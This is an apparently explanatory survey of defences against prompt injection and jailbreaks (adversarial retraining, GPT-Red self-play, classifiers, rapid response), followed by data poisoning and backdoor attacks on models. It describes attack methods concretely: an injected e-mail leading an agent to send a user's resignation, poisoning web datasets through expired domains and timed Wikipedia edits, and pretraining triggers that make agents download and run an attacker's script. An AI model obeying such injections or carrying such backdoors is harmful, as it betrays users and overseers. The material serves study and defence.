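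Shi and colleagues also ran an easier test of 1,799 prompts containing injections built against Gemini 2.0, using five tools left out of the training. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. The researchers say they would have drawn the wrong conclusion if they had run only this test.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of retraining, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable. Greater capability doesn't necessarily improve robustness, and the team found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. Shi and colleagues also say that adversarial training caused no noticeable loss of general ability. Their main evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a public leaderboard. We can't tell from this how it would have scored without the adversarial data.

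Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt cut TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. With Gemini 2.0, the warning alone cut the rate to 10.8%. The warning therefore reduced the attack's success far more than retraining did in this scenario. However, the warning has a practical drawback, because users sometimes want an agent to share private data, such as a passport number for an airline booking. Every attack in the test needed only one forbidden function call, so Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning would work less well against longer attacks.

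### Atlas: training an attacker

DeepMind's attacks searched for injections using programs that didn't improve with practice, whereas OpenAI trained its attacker. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an early version, which used automatic rules to check whether each attack had achieved its goal. OpenAI also rewarded the attacker for attacks that differed from its earlier ones, because a model that finds one successful trick otherwise tends to repeat it.

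OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated attacks on a product, the Atlas web browser, whose agent can read pages, click and type for the user. The attacker is a language model that writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise its text and try again several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to outside users, so its own attacker has an advantage over them.

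Reinforcement learning suits this task because an attack may need tens or hundreds of steps, and the attacker learns only at the end whether it worked. In OpenAI's example, the attacker put a malicious e-mail in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the e-mail, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

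OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent, prioritizing attacks that the current version failed to resist, and released it to all Atlas users. It also used records of successful attacks to improve the monitoring and the safety instructions around the model. If outsiders attack Atlas, the company can imitate their methods and use them in the same process.

The account gives no success rates from before or after the update. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections. The account is therefore useful as a description of a working process, but not as evidence of how much the process helped.

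OpenAI published more detail in July 2026, when it described a stronger attacker called GPT-Red. It trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks improve together:

1. The system chooses a task, a target model, a forbidden outcome and a place where the attacker may insert text.
2. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the target and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and GPT-Red gets no reward for it.
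4. The target attempts the task with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The target earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
6. Training updates both models.

The reward for finishing the task matters because without it, the target could learn to resist attacks by refusing to do anything. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single target tended to use a narrow set of attacks, so they used many targets with different weaknesses. Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

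In a replica of a 2025 prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers had succeeded in 13%, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). Part of the gap is probably due to GPT-Red's ability to test attacks on the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better once it could query the target. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may find types of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't try.

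OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation of the agent, GPT-Red got the real one to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Weaker versions of GPT-Red had already helped train earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's summary. One type of attack imitates the target model's own reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's instruction as something it has already decided. The success rate of this attack reached at least 95% against GPT-5.1 but was below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6.

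Wallace and colleagues made the test harder by training on the weaker half of a set of attacks and testing on the stronger half. They also excluded some datasets and all coding tasks for agents from training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these held-out tests. GPT-Red's fresh attacks on the new model in the competition scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time. OpenAI says the model's ordinary abilities didn't decline and it didn't start refusing legitimate requests, but the summary gives no figures for this.

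### Constitutional Classifiers: retraining a filter

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and train separate classifiers to check its inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, uses this approach against universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden questions. These are especially worrying because somebody who wants to build a weapon needs answers to a series of questions.

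The developers first write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content that the system should block or allow. A language model uses the list to generate training examples. The developers vary the form of these examples and add a large collection of harmless requests and replies to help prevent false alarms. They then train one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. The output classifier checks the reply while the model is still writing it, and the input classifier looks for attempts to get round the output check. When a new threat appears, the developers can change the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

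A weakness of the output classifier was that it evaluated each reply in isolation. If a user and a chatbot had agreed to call dangerous chemicals by the names of kitchen ingredients, the chatbot's reply might read like a recipe, and only the earlier messages would show what it meant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) therefore introduced an exchange classifier, which evaluates each reply together with the conversation that led to it.

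Reading the whole conversation takes more computation, so the new system works in two stages. The first classifier uses little computation and checks all the traffic. It passes only suspicious conversations to a second classifier that uses more. If the first check takes 1 unit of computation, the second takes 50, and 2% of conversations need both, the average is 2 units per conversation instead of 50. The system also uses linear probes, which calculate a weighted sum of numbers inside the language model, much like the score in the mail-filter example. The language model has already computed these numbers to write its reply, so the probes add very little computation. Perez and Sharma report that the complete system needs one fortieth of the computation of their basic exchange classifier.

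Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system. None found an attack that made it answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is good evidence that the system resists universal jailbreaks, but an attack that got full answers to seven of the questions wouldn't count as a success, even though seven answers might be enough to do serious harm.

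The system refused 0.05% of real traffic, which would be 5,000 refusals a day on a service with 10 million daily requests. Some of those refusals would be correct, so the share of wrongly refused requests should be lower than 0.05%.

### Rapid response to a new attack

Even a good filter will eventually miss an attack. Rapid response, which Peng and colleagues introduced in *Rapid Response* (2024), is meant to shorten the time between the first successful attack and the repair. Suppose a developer notices five conversations that use a new jailbreak. Five examples are too few to train on, so a language model writes many variants that differ in wording and forbidden topic. The developer then fine-tunes the filter on these variants.

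In Peng and colleagues' tests on their own benchmark, fine-tuning the filter substantially reduced the success rate of the attacks it was trained on and of related attacks it wasn't, but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. Generating variants was important for getting protection from so few examples. A developer should therefore check a new filter on attacks that none of the training examples came from, and on a large sample of ordinary requests.

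OpenAI also calls its work on Atlas a rapid response loop. The main difference is that OpenAI tries to find new attacks before outsiders do, and retrains the agent as well as improving the safeguards around it. OpenAI published no success rates for Atlas, so this work doesn't provide a second measurement of the method.

Retraining a filter on new jailbreaks can't help the first victims of an attack. If it takes three days to notice a jailbreak and one to retrain the filter, attackers have four days to use the jailbreak. They may go unnoticed for much longer if they attack only a few people. Because some of the training examples come from attackers, retraining also carries the usual risk of data poisoning.

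Each repair should also leave the earlier ones intact. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety that OpenAI published with it, describes how OpenAI tested the model again on jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing before releasing it in September 2026. In another test of known jailbreaks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Including these prompts shows whether the model has learned more than the habits of one attacker.

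### Robustness figures from the second half of 2026

Developers now publish prompt-injection results for most major models, but they measure success in different ways. Some count successful attempts, and others give the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model attacked | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | 1 | 0.2% |
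| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, in OpenAI's card | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, in OpenAI's card | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own, text from third parties | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own, text from third parties | Average per attempt | 0.21% |

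Gray Swan is a security company that collects attacks through public competitions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's July card. Attacks had a success rate over 15 attempts of 5.5% against Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 16.5% against Muse Spark, the best model from another company. OpenAI's September test used 1,810 attacks from competitions held in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol has different results in the two cards, so the attacks or settings probably differed, and Opus 5's 2.0% isn't directly comparable with Astra's 8.5%.

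The same card gives GPT-5.5 a success rate of 20.8% over 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Training on GPT-Red's attacks seems to have made almost no difference on this outside test, even though OpenAI's own tests showed large improvements. A competitor published the comparison, and GPT-5.5's training had already used earlier versions of GPT-Red, but the result is still a strong warning that a model can learn to resist its own training attacker without becoming much harder for others to attack.

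GPT-6 Astra, which continued the same kind of training, improved on the outside test as well, from 27.0% to 8.5%. But OpenAI tested a version with safeguards switched on, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from retraining.

OpenAI's own figures also depend heavily on who writes the malicious text. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Its failure rate was about 75 times higher for indirect injections, in which the malicious instructions arrive in e-mails, web pages and other material that the agent reads. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 did slightly better than Sol on indirect injections, with failure rates of 3.32% and 2.94%.

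Attack success depends just as much on the kind of task. In February 2026, attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the same model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 improved most at resisting prompt injection in coding, computer use and browser use.

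The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser test scenarios. The result is impressive, but a sample this small can't rule out rare failures. If attacks worked in 2% of similar scenarios, a test of 129 would find none about 7% of the time. Real attackers can also choose websites and methods that the test left out.

### Retraining the model or the filter

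A filter is usually quicker to update than the language model because the developer can replace it without changing the model. The same filter can also protect several models. Anthropic tested new safeguards on its browser agents by giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The safeguards reduced the share of successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.8% to 2.0% without any change to the model. On the newer Opus 4.5, they reduced it from 8.0% to 1.4%. The previous safeguards had reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 7.6%, so having a filter does not guarantee much protection.

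Retraining a language model takes longer than updating a filter because the developer has to check all the model's other abilities again. The developer doesn't always have to wait for the next major model, though. OpenAI released a retrained Atlas agent between major models. After retraining, the protection adds little or nothing to the cost of each request, whereas a filter has to check every request.

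Both filters and retraining can make a system refuse legitimate requests. A filter's errors are easier to measure and control, because the developer can run it on past traffic and change the threshold for blocking. Constitutional Classifiers++, for example, has a refusal rate of 0.05%. DeepMind and OpenAI both say that retraining didn't make their models less useful, but neither gives an equivalent figure for real traffic. In principle, a retrained model has an advantage with prompt injections because it can ignore the malicious instruction and still finish the user's task. A filter that blocks the whole e-mail may prevent the attack but also leave the user without the summary they asked for.

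A filter leaves the model's weakness in place, so an attacker who gets past it faces an unprotected model. Someone who steals the model's parameters can run it without the filter. Filters are also less effective against persistent attackers. In the computer-use test of Opus 4.6, safeguards lowered the attack success rate over 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Retraining the model protects best against attacks like those in its training data. Gemini's results with the calendar function show how little protection may carry over to a new tool. Later fine-tuning can also weaken the protection, and a customer may do this unintentionally.

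When a new attack appears, it makes sense to update the filter first, then use the attack and its variants in the model's next round of training. In coding tests of Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, adding safeguards reduced an adaptive attacker's success rate on single attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%, according to VentureBeat.

For an agent that can spend money or send private data, 2% is still a lot. Developers can reduce the damage by limiting what the agent can do. Shi and colleagues recommend adding designs such as CaMeL, which treats the language model as an untrusted part of the system. OpenAI advises Atlas users to stay logged out of websites when the task allows, give the agent narrow instructions, and check any purchase or e-mail before confirming it.

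## How poisoned data enters training and retraining

Retraining data includes user reports, submitted files, live traffic and, for language models, scraped web pages and conversations with users. An attacker who can guess what the developer will collect can add to any of these without breaking into the developer's systems.

### Incidents on record

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Some of the abuse came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, which involves no learning, although people often cite Tay as proof that users can poison a chatbot. In its public statement, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack and didn't explain how much of the rest came from training.

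Spammers attacked Gmail's filter more directly, by marking large numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Vassilev and colleagues count at least four large attempts. In the malware case, someone uploaded many altered copies of one piece of ransomware to a public scanning service within a short time. Some of the copies no longer ran, but detectors still assigned them to the same family, so a developer who used them would have trained a model on broken files labeled as ransomware.

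These incidents show that attackers try to poison live systems. They are weaker evidence that these attempts succeed, because outsiders can't see how much the attempts changed Gmail's filter or any malware detector.

Demonstrations give better measurements because researchers can compare a poisoned system with a clean one. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) mentions an early example, in which Chung and Mok attacked Autograph, a program that writes signatures for malicious network traffic and updates itself as traffic arrives. They got it to learn signatures that matched harmless traffic, so a network that relied on those signatures would have blocked its own users.

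### Flipping labels

The simplest poison is an ordinary example with the wrong label. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) took 8,000 images of handwritten digits and gave random wrong labels to a randomly chosen 5%, 10% or 20% of them. With 20% of the labels wrong, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 90.05% to 83.00%. The accuracy of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fell only from 94.75% to 94.00%.

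Random flips are a weak attack because they spread the errors over nine wrong classes. About 80% of the 3s still have the label 3, and only about 2% have the label 8. An attacker who wants the model to mistake 3s for 8s would do better to flip only the labels of 3s, and to change them all to 8. Each digit makes up about 10% of the images, so flipping 5% of all the labels is enough to mislabel half of the 3s as 8s.

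Label flipping did more damage to systems that detect attacks on internet-connected devices. In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) retrained four kinds of model on poisoned traffic data, and flipped labels reduced accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and neural networks suffered most, and the tree-based models were again more stable. Accuracy may also understate the harm. On one clean dataset, the random forest had 99.29% accuracy but an F1 score of only 74.24%, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The model probably already did badly on some rare kinds of attack, and poison aimed at those would barely change its overall accuracy.

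### Choosing the most harmful examples

An attacker can also calculate which examples would do the most damage. In an optimised availability attack, he solves

maximise over P the loss of F(ω(D ∪ P)) on clean test data,

where D is the clean training data, P is the poison, and ω(D ∪ P) stands for the parameters that training produces from both together.

A spam filter might score each message from 0 to 10 and block anything above the midpoint between the average legitimate score and the average spam score. If nine legitimate messages average 2 and the spam averages 8, the threshold is 5. An attacker then adds one message to the training data, labeled "legitimate". A message that scores 5 raises the legitimate average to 2.3 and the threshold to 5.15. One that scores 10 raises the average to 2.8 and the threshold to 5.4, moving the threshold more than twice as far.

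In most models, the attacker has to search for the best poisoned example, and testing each candidate requires a new training run. The attacker can save time by estimating how a small change to a poisoned example would change the trained parameters, then using that gradient to adjust the example. According to Khan and Abusaqer, Biggio and colleagues did foundational work of this kind on support vector machines, classifiers that depend on the training points closest to the decision boundary.

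### Poison with correct labels

An attacker who doesn't control the labels can use clean-label poisoning. Shafahi and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced a method called feature collision, which makes a model misclassify one chosen input. Suppose the attacker wants a particular picture of an airplane to pass as a frog:

1. He takes an ordinary picture of a frog.
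2. He changes its pixels slightly. People still see a frog, but the network's internal description of the picture now nearly matches its description of the airplane.
3. He puts the altered picture where the developer will collect it, and a labeller correctly labels it "frog".
4. The developer retrains the model. To get the altered frog right, training moves the decision boundary, and the airplane may end up on the frog side as well.

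For the second step, the attacker looks for the image x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where t is the airplane, b is the original frog, and φ gives the numbers that the network computes just before its final classification. The first term pulls the poison towards the airplane in the network's description, and the second keeps it looking like the frog. The constant β sets the balance.

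The attacker never alters the airplane picture, so checking inputs after deployment finds nothing unusual. A test of overall accuracy is also unlikely to reveal the attack, because only one picture needs to be misclassified. The attack's weakness is that the attacker has to know φ. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) points out that different networks represent the same picture differently, so poison made for one network may fail against another. Several poisoned images work better than one. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that surrounds the airplane with altered frogs, so that the decision boundary has to bend around the whole group.

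Feature collision suits cases where the developer retrains only the last layer of the network. If the whole network changes, the descriptions of the frog and the airplane can move apart again. Gradient matching deals with this by imitating a training step. The attacker computes the gradient that would train the model to classify the airplane as a frog, then alters correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. Suppose the model has two parameters and the target gradient is (3, 4). Images with a gradient of (4, −3) don't help the attacker, because the two directions are at right angles. If he alters the images so that their gradient is (2, 3), the directions almost coincide, and each step that improves the model on the poisoned frog images also pushes it towards the mistake. The match is only approximate, because the attacker usually has to compute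 the gradients on a substitute model and they change during training.

### Planting and firing a trigger

A backdoor isn't limited to one chosen picture, because it works on any input to which the attacker can add the trigger. Gu and colleagues planted one in a classifier of handwritten digits like this:

1. Choose a trigger that ordinary data doesn't contain. They used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images.
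2. Copy some of the training images, add the trigger, and give the copies the label the attacker wants.
3. Add the copies to the training data and train the model.
4. Test the model on ordinary images to confirm that its accuracy looks normal.
5. After deployment, add the trigger to any input that should get the wrong answer.

Across all 90 ways of making the model read one digit as another, the attack raised the error rate on ordinary images by at most 0.17 percentage points and failed on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger.

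The earlier mail filter shows why ordinary tests miss this. It blocks a message when 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 0.5 is above zero, and the highest score any message can get is 4.5. Suppose the filter has a fourth input, x₄, which is 1 if the message contains a certain made-up word and 0 otherwise. The spammer sends spam containing the word and marks it "not spam". Training can fit these examples by giving x₄ a weight of −5, so every message with the word scores −0.5 or less and gets through. Messages without the word keep their original scores.

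Khan and Abusaqer planted a backdoor in the same models they had used for label flipping. Their trigger was a white square of 3 by 3 pixels. These are the results on handwritten digits with 20% poison:

| Model | Accuracy, no poison | Accuracy, flipped labels | Accuracy, backdoor | Attack success rate, backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 90.05% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |
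| Linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 79.05% | 82.85% | 99.56% |
| Random forest | 94.75% | 94.00% | 94.25% | 100% |

Of the three models, the random forest was the most resistant to flipped labels but the least resistant to the backdoor. With only 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was above 96% for all three models, on both digits and pictures of clothing.

Gu and colleagues also attacked a detector of US traffic signs, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers. The detector misclassified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. The attack also worked on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note. The bomb version was less well hidden than the others. Its accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a developer who checked each class separately might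 have noticed.

A developer who fine-tunes somebody else's model can inherit a backdoor even if all their own data is clean. When researchers retrained the last layers of a poisoned US traffic-sign model on clean Swedish signs, the new model had 74.9% accuracy on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the backdoor's trigger. An attacker can strengthen the effect before publishing the model by amplifying the neurons that respond to the trigger. Amplifying them by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but also lowered ordinary accuracy to 68.3%.

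### Moving a detector a little at a time

Frequent retraining also allows an attacker to work gradually. Suppose a detector accepts any reading within a distance r of its centre, c. At each retraining, it moves the centre to the average of the readings it has accepted since the last one. Clean readings average 0, and the detector accepts all of them. The attacker supplies a share f of the data and always places it at the upper edge of what the detector accepts, c + r. The new centre is

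(1 − f) · 0 + f · (c + r) = f(c + r).

With f = 0.1, the centre moves from 0 to 0.1r, then to 0.11r and 0.111r. It stops moving when c = f(c + r), which gives

c = f · r/(1 − f).

For f = 0.1 this is about 0.11r, so the attacker gains very little however long the attack continues. For f = 0.5, the centre moves to 0.5r, then 0.75r, then 0.875r, and approaches r.

To make the detector accept a harmful reading at 1.5r, the attacker has to move the centre by at least 0.5r, which requires controlling more than a third of the data. With 40%, the attacker needs two retrainings, because the centre moves to 0.4r and then to 0.56r. Retraining on the whole history instead of only the latest readings slows the attacker down but doesn't change where the centre ends up.

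The formula holds only while the detector accepts all the clean readings. If they range from −0.5r to 0.5r, the detector begins to reject the lowest ones once the centre passes 0.5r. The average of the remaining clean readings then rises, which pushes the centre further. An attacker with a share above one half can eventually make the detector reject all the clean data. Only the attacker's readings then remain, and each retraining moves the centre by another r.

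A single spammer will rarely supply a third of the mail that a large provider trains on. Industrial sensors are more worrying. An attacker who has taken over one sensor controls all its readings, so f is 1 for any detector that monitors only that sensor. A gradual attack also looks much like the ordinary drift that makes retraining necessary. The attack is harder if the detector also checks that pressure, temperature and flow are consistent, because the attacker then has to falsify several signals so that they agree.

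### Getting into web-scale datasets

The training data for large models comes from so many sources that no attacker could supply even 1% of it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how much of it an ordinary person could alter, and how much that would cost.

The first attack uses expired domains. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a domain expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures under the old captions. In 2023, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for no more than $60 a year. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

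The team bought some of these domains and recorded who requested the images, without serving any poison. Over six months, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads of the datasets. To see what an attacker would gain, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image as the attacker wanted in 60% of trials. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as obscene succeeded more than 90% of the time.

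Their second attack relies on timing malicious edits to Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but many datasets use the site's official snapshots, which copy articles in a predictable order. The team could predict when a snapshot would reach a given article, mostly to within about 30 minutes. About a third of the reversals in their data took longer than an hour, so a well-timed edit would often get into the snapshot and stay there after editors had corrected the live page.

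From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. They calculated this from past edits and didn't alter any articles. Edit limits and account blocks would make the real share much smaller. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains this way. In one dataset, they found a single domain whose new owner had replaced the images, but only with advertisements. They found no such domain in LAION-400M. Several datasets have since added checks that detect altered images.

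### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) is by Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. It reports that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned samples however much text a large language model trains on. Researchers used to state the attacker's task as a percentage of the training data. If that were right, bigger models would be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to write more poison.

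Their backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 training tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of training data and number of poisoned documents (100, 250 or 500), for a total of 72 models.

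With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size tested. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a success, and the rises exceeded 200. The attack failed with 100 documents, so the threshold lies between 100 and 250.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If poisoning required a fixed percentage of the training data, the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, would have taken around 5,400 documents to poison.

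Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviour. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another made a fine-tuned chatbot answer harmful requests that contained the trigger. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

The study has limits. A model is easy to train to produce gibberish, which does little harm compared with leaking data or running a malicious program. The largest model was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors from pre-training would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

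A fixed count also doesn't describe every kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how poison lowers a model's general quality when there is no trigger. In their training runs, the damage was roughly C · pᵃ, where p is the poisoned share of the data. Near the bottom of a smooth loss curve, a should be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage, but the measured values weren't whole numbers. The team attributes this to models learning much of what they know from rare examples. In a simplified model of such data, a depends on how common extreme examples are and how plentiful the data is. For one typical setting, a is about 0.67 when data is scarce and 1.5 when it is abundant, so a tenth of the poison does about a fifth or a thirtieth of the damage, respectively. The mathematics covers only a kind of linear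 regression, and the link to language models is still a hypothesis.

### Posting 250 documents

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined whether an attacker could get enough poison into a web crawl by posting comments on other people's pages. They simulated the process on real crawled pages:

- 3.4% of the pages had a comment section.
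- 71.9% of the inserted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page.
- 5.5% of the pages that remained passed the filters for spam, language and quality.

Multiplying these gives 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to poison 250, and the team's range is 100,000 to a million. An attacker who skips pages without comments would have to post on only about 6,300. But many sites would delete the comments or require a login, and a bot can't know which pages a crawler will visit.

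A page with a poisoned comment also differs from one of the 250 poisoned documents, because the comments averaged 37.5 words and the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Comments are therefore a plausible way to get poisoned text into training data, but the simulation doesn't show that 250 of them would plant a backdoor. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements, because their text doesn't appear in what the crawler saves.

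### Backdoors that survive further training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in finished agents. They poisoned only the pre-training data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train the models into agents that type commands on a user's computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker could change the script at any time without modifying the model again.

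One trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request at that company. The team also compared two kinds of poisoned document: sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command, and ordinary-looking technical notes stating that this path or string calls for the command.

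With 0.1% poison, the technical notes and the file-path trigger, the largest model, a 4-billion-parameter agent, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. Poisoning with sample conversations produced a rate of only 3.2% on the largest model, and technical notes with the rare-string trigger produced 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never ran the command without the trigger.

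However, 0.1% of this training data was about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts, again counting 32 attempts for each. The poisoned documents were short and totalled about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250-document study. A similar amount of poison had a much weaker effect, probably because the behaviour was harder to learn and had to survive more training.

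It is also unclear whether larger models retain more of the effects of poisoning. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favoured one company over a competitor, and found that larger models lost more of the bias during later training. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in one with 709 million. The use of a trigger may explain the different results. Clean training data contains many ordinary answers that can correct a general bias, but no examples of a secret trigger followed by a harmless response.

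## Detecting and removing poisoned data and backdoors

The voting methods described earlier limit the effect of a few poisoned samples without finding them. Most other defences try to detect the poison in the training data or the finished model. These all rely on some difference between poisoned and clean data, and an attacker who knows which difference a defence uses can try to remove it.

### Filtering samples before training

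Data sanitisation means removing suspicious samples before training. The simplest version discards outliers, which are samples far from the others with the same label. In the earlier spam-filter example, one poisoned message that scored 10 and was labelled "legitimate" raised the blocking threshold from 5 to 5.4. If the developer discards every "legitimate" message that scores above 5, the attacker can still raise the threshold to 5.4, but needs four messages that score 5 to do it.

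An outlier filter also needs a reference for what is normal, and poisoned data can distort that reference. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) notes that one well-known family of outlier defences becomes much less effective without a trusted clean dataset. Once 30% of the data is poisoned, an attacker can exploit the filter to do more harm.

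Reject on Negative Impact tests a sample's effect on the model rather than its appearance. The developer trains the model with and without the sample, measures both versions on trusted data, and drops the sample if adding it lowers accuracy. This suits poison meant to reduce the model's overall accuracy, but it needs roughly one additional training run per sample, which Chen and colleagues consider infeasible for deep networks. It also misses backdoors, because the trusted data doesn't contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues' backdoors in digit recognition barely changed the error rate on ordinary images even with all the poisoned images included, so the effect of a single one would be far too small to measure.

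### Spectral signatures

An image with a small trigger looks ordinary when compared pixel by pixel. But a network that has learned the backdoor must react strongly to the trigger, because the trigger alone decides the answer. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, therefore look for poison in the network's internal representation, the list of numbers that one of its later layers computes for each image:

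1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Take all the images with one label, and record the representation of each.
3. Centre the representations by subtracting their average.
4. Find the direction in which the centred representations vary most. (Mathematically, this is the top singular vector.)
5. Score each image by the square of its position along that direction.
6. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected.
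7. Repeat for every label, then train a new network from scratch on what remains.

Suppose the representation has only two numbers. Eight clean images labelled "bird" lie in pairs at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and two poisoned ones lie at (5, 0). The average is (1, 0), so centring moves the poisoned images to (4, 0). The points vary most along the first number, so the poisoned images each score 16 and no clean image scores more than 4. If two poisoned images are expected, the method removes the three highest-scoring images, including one clean one.

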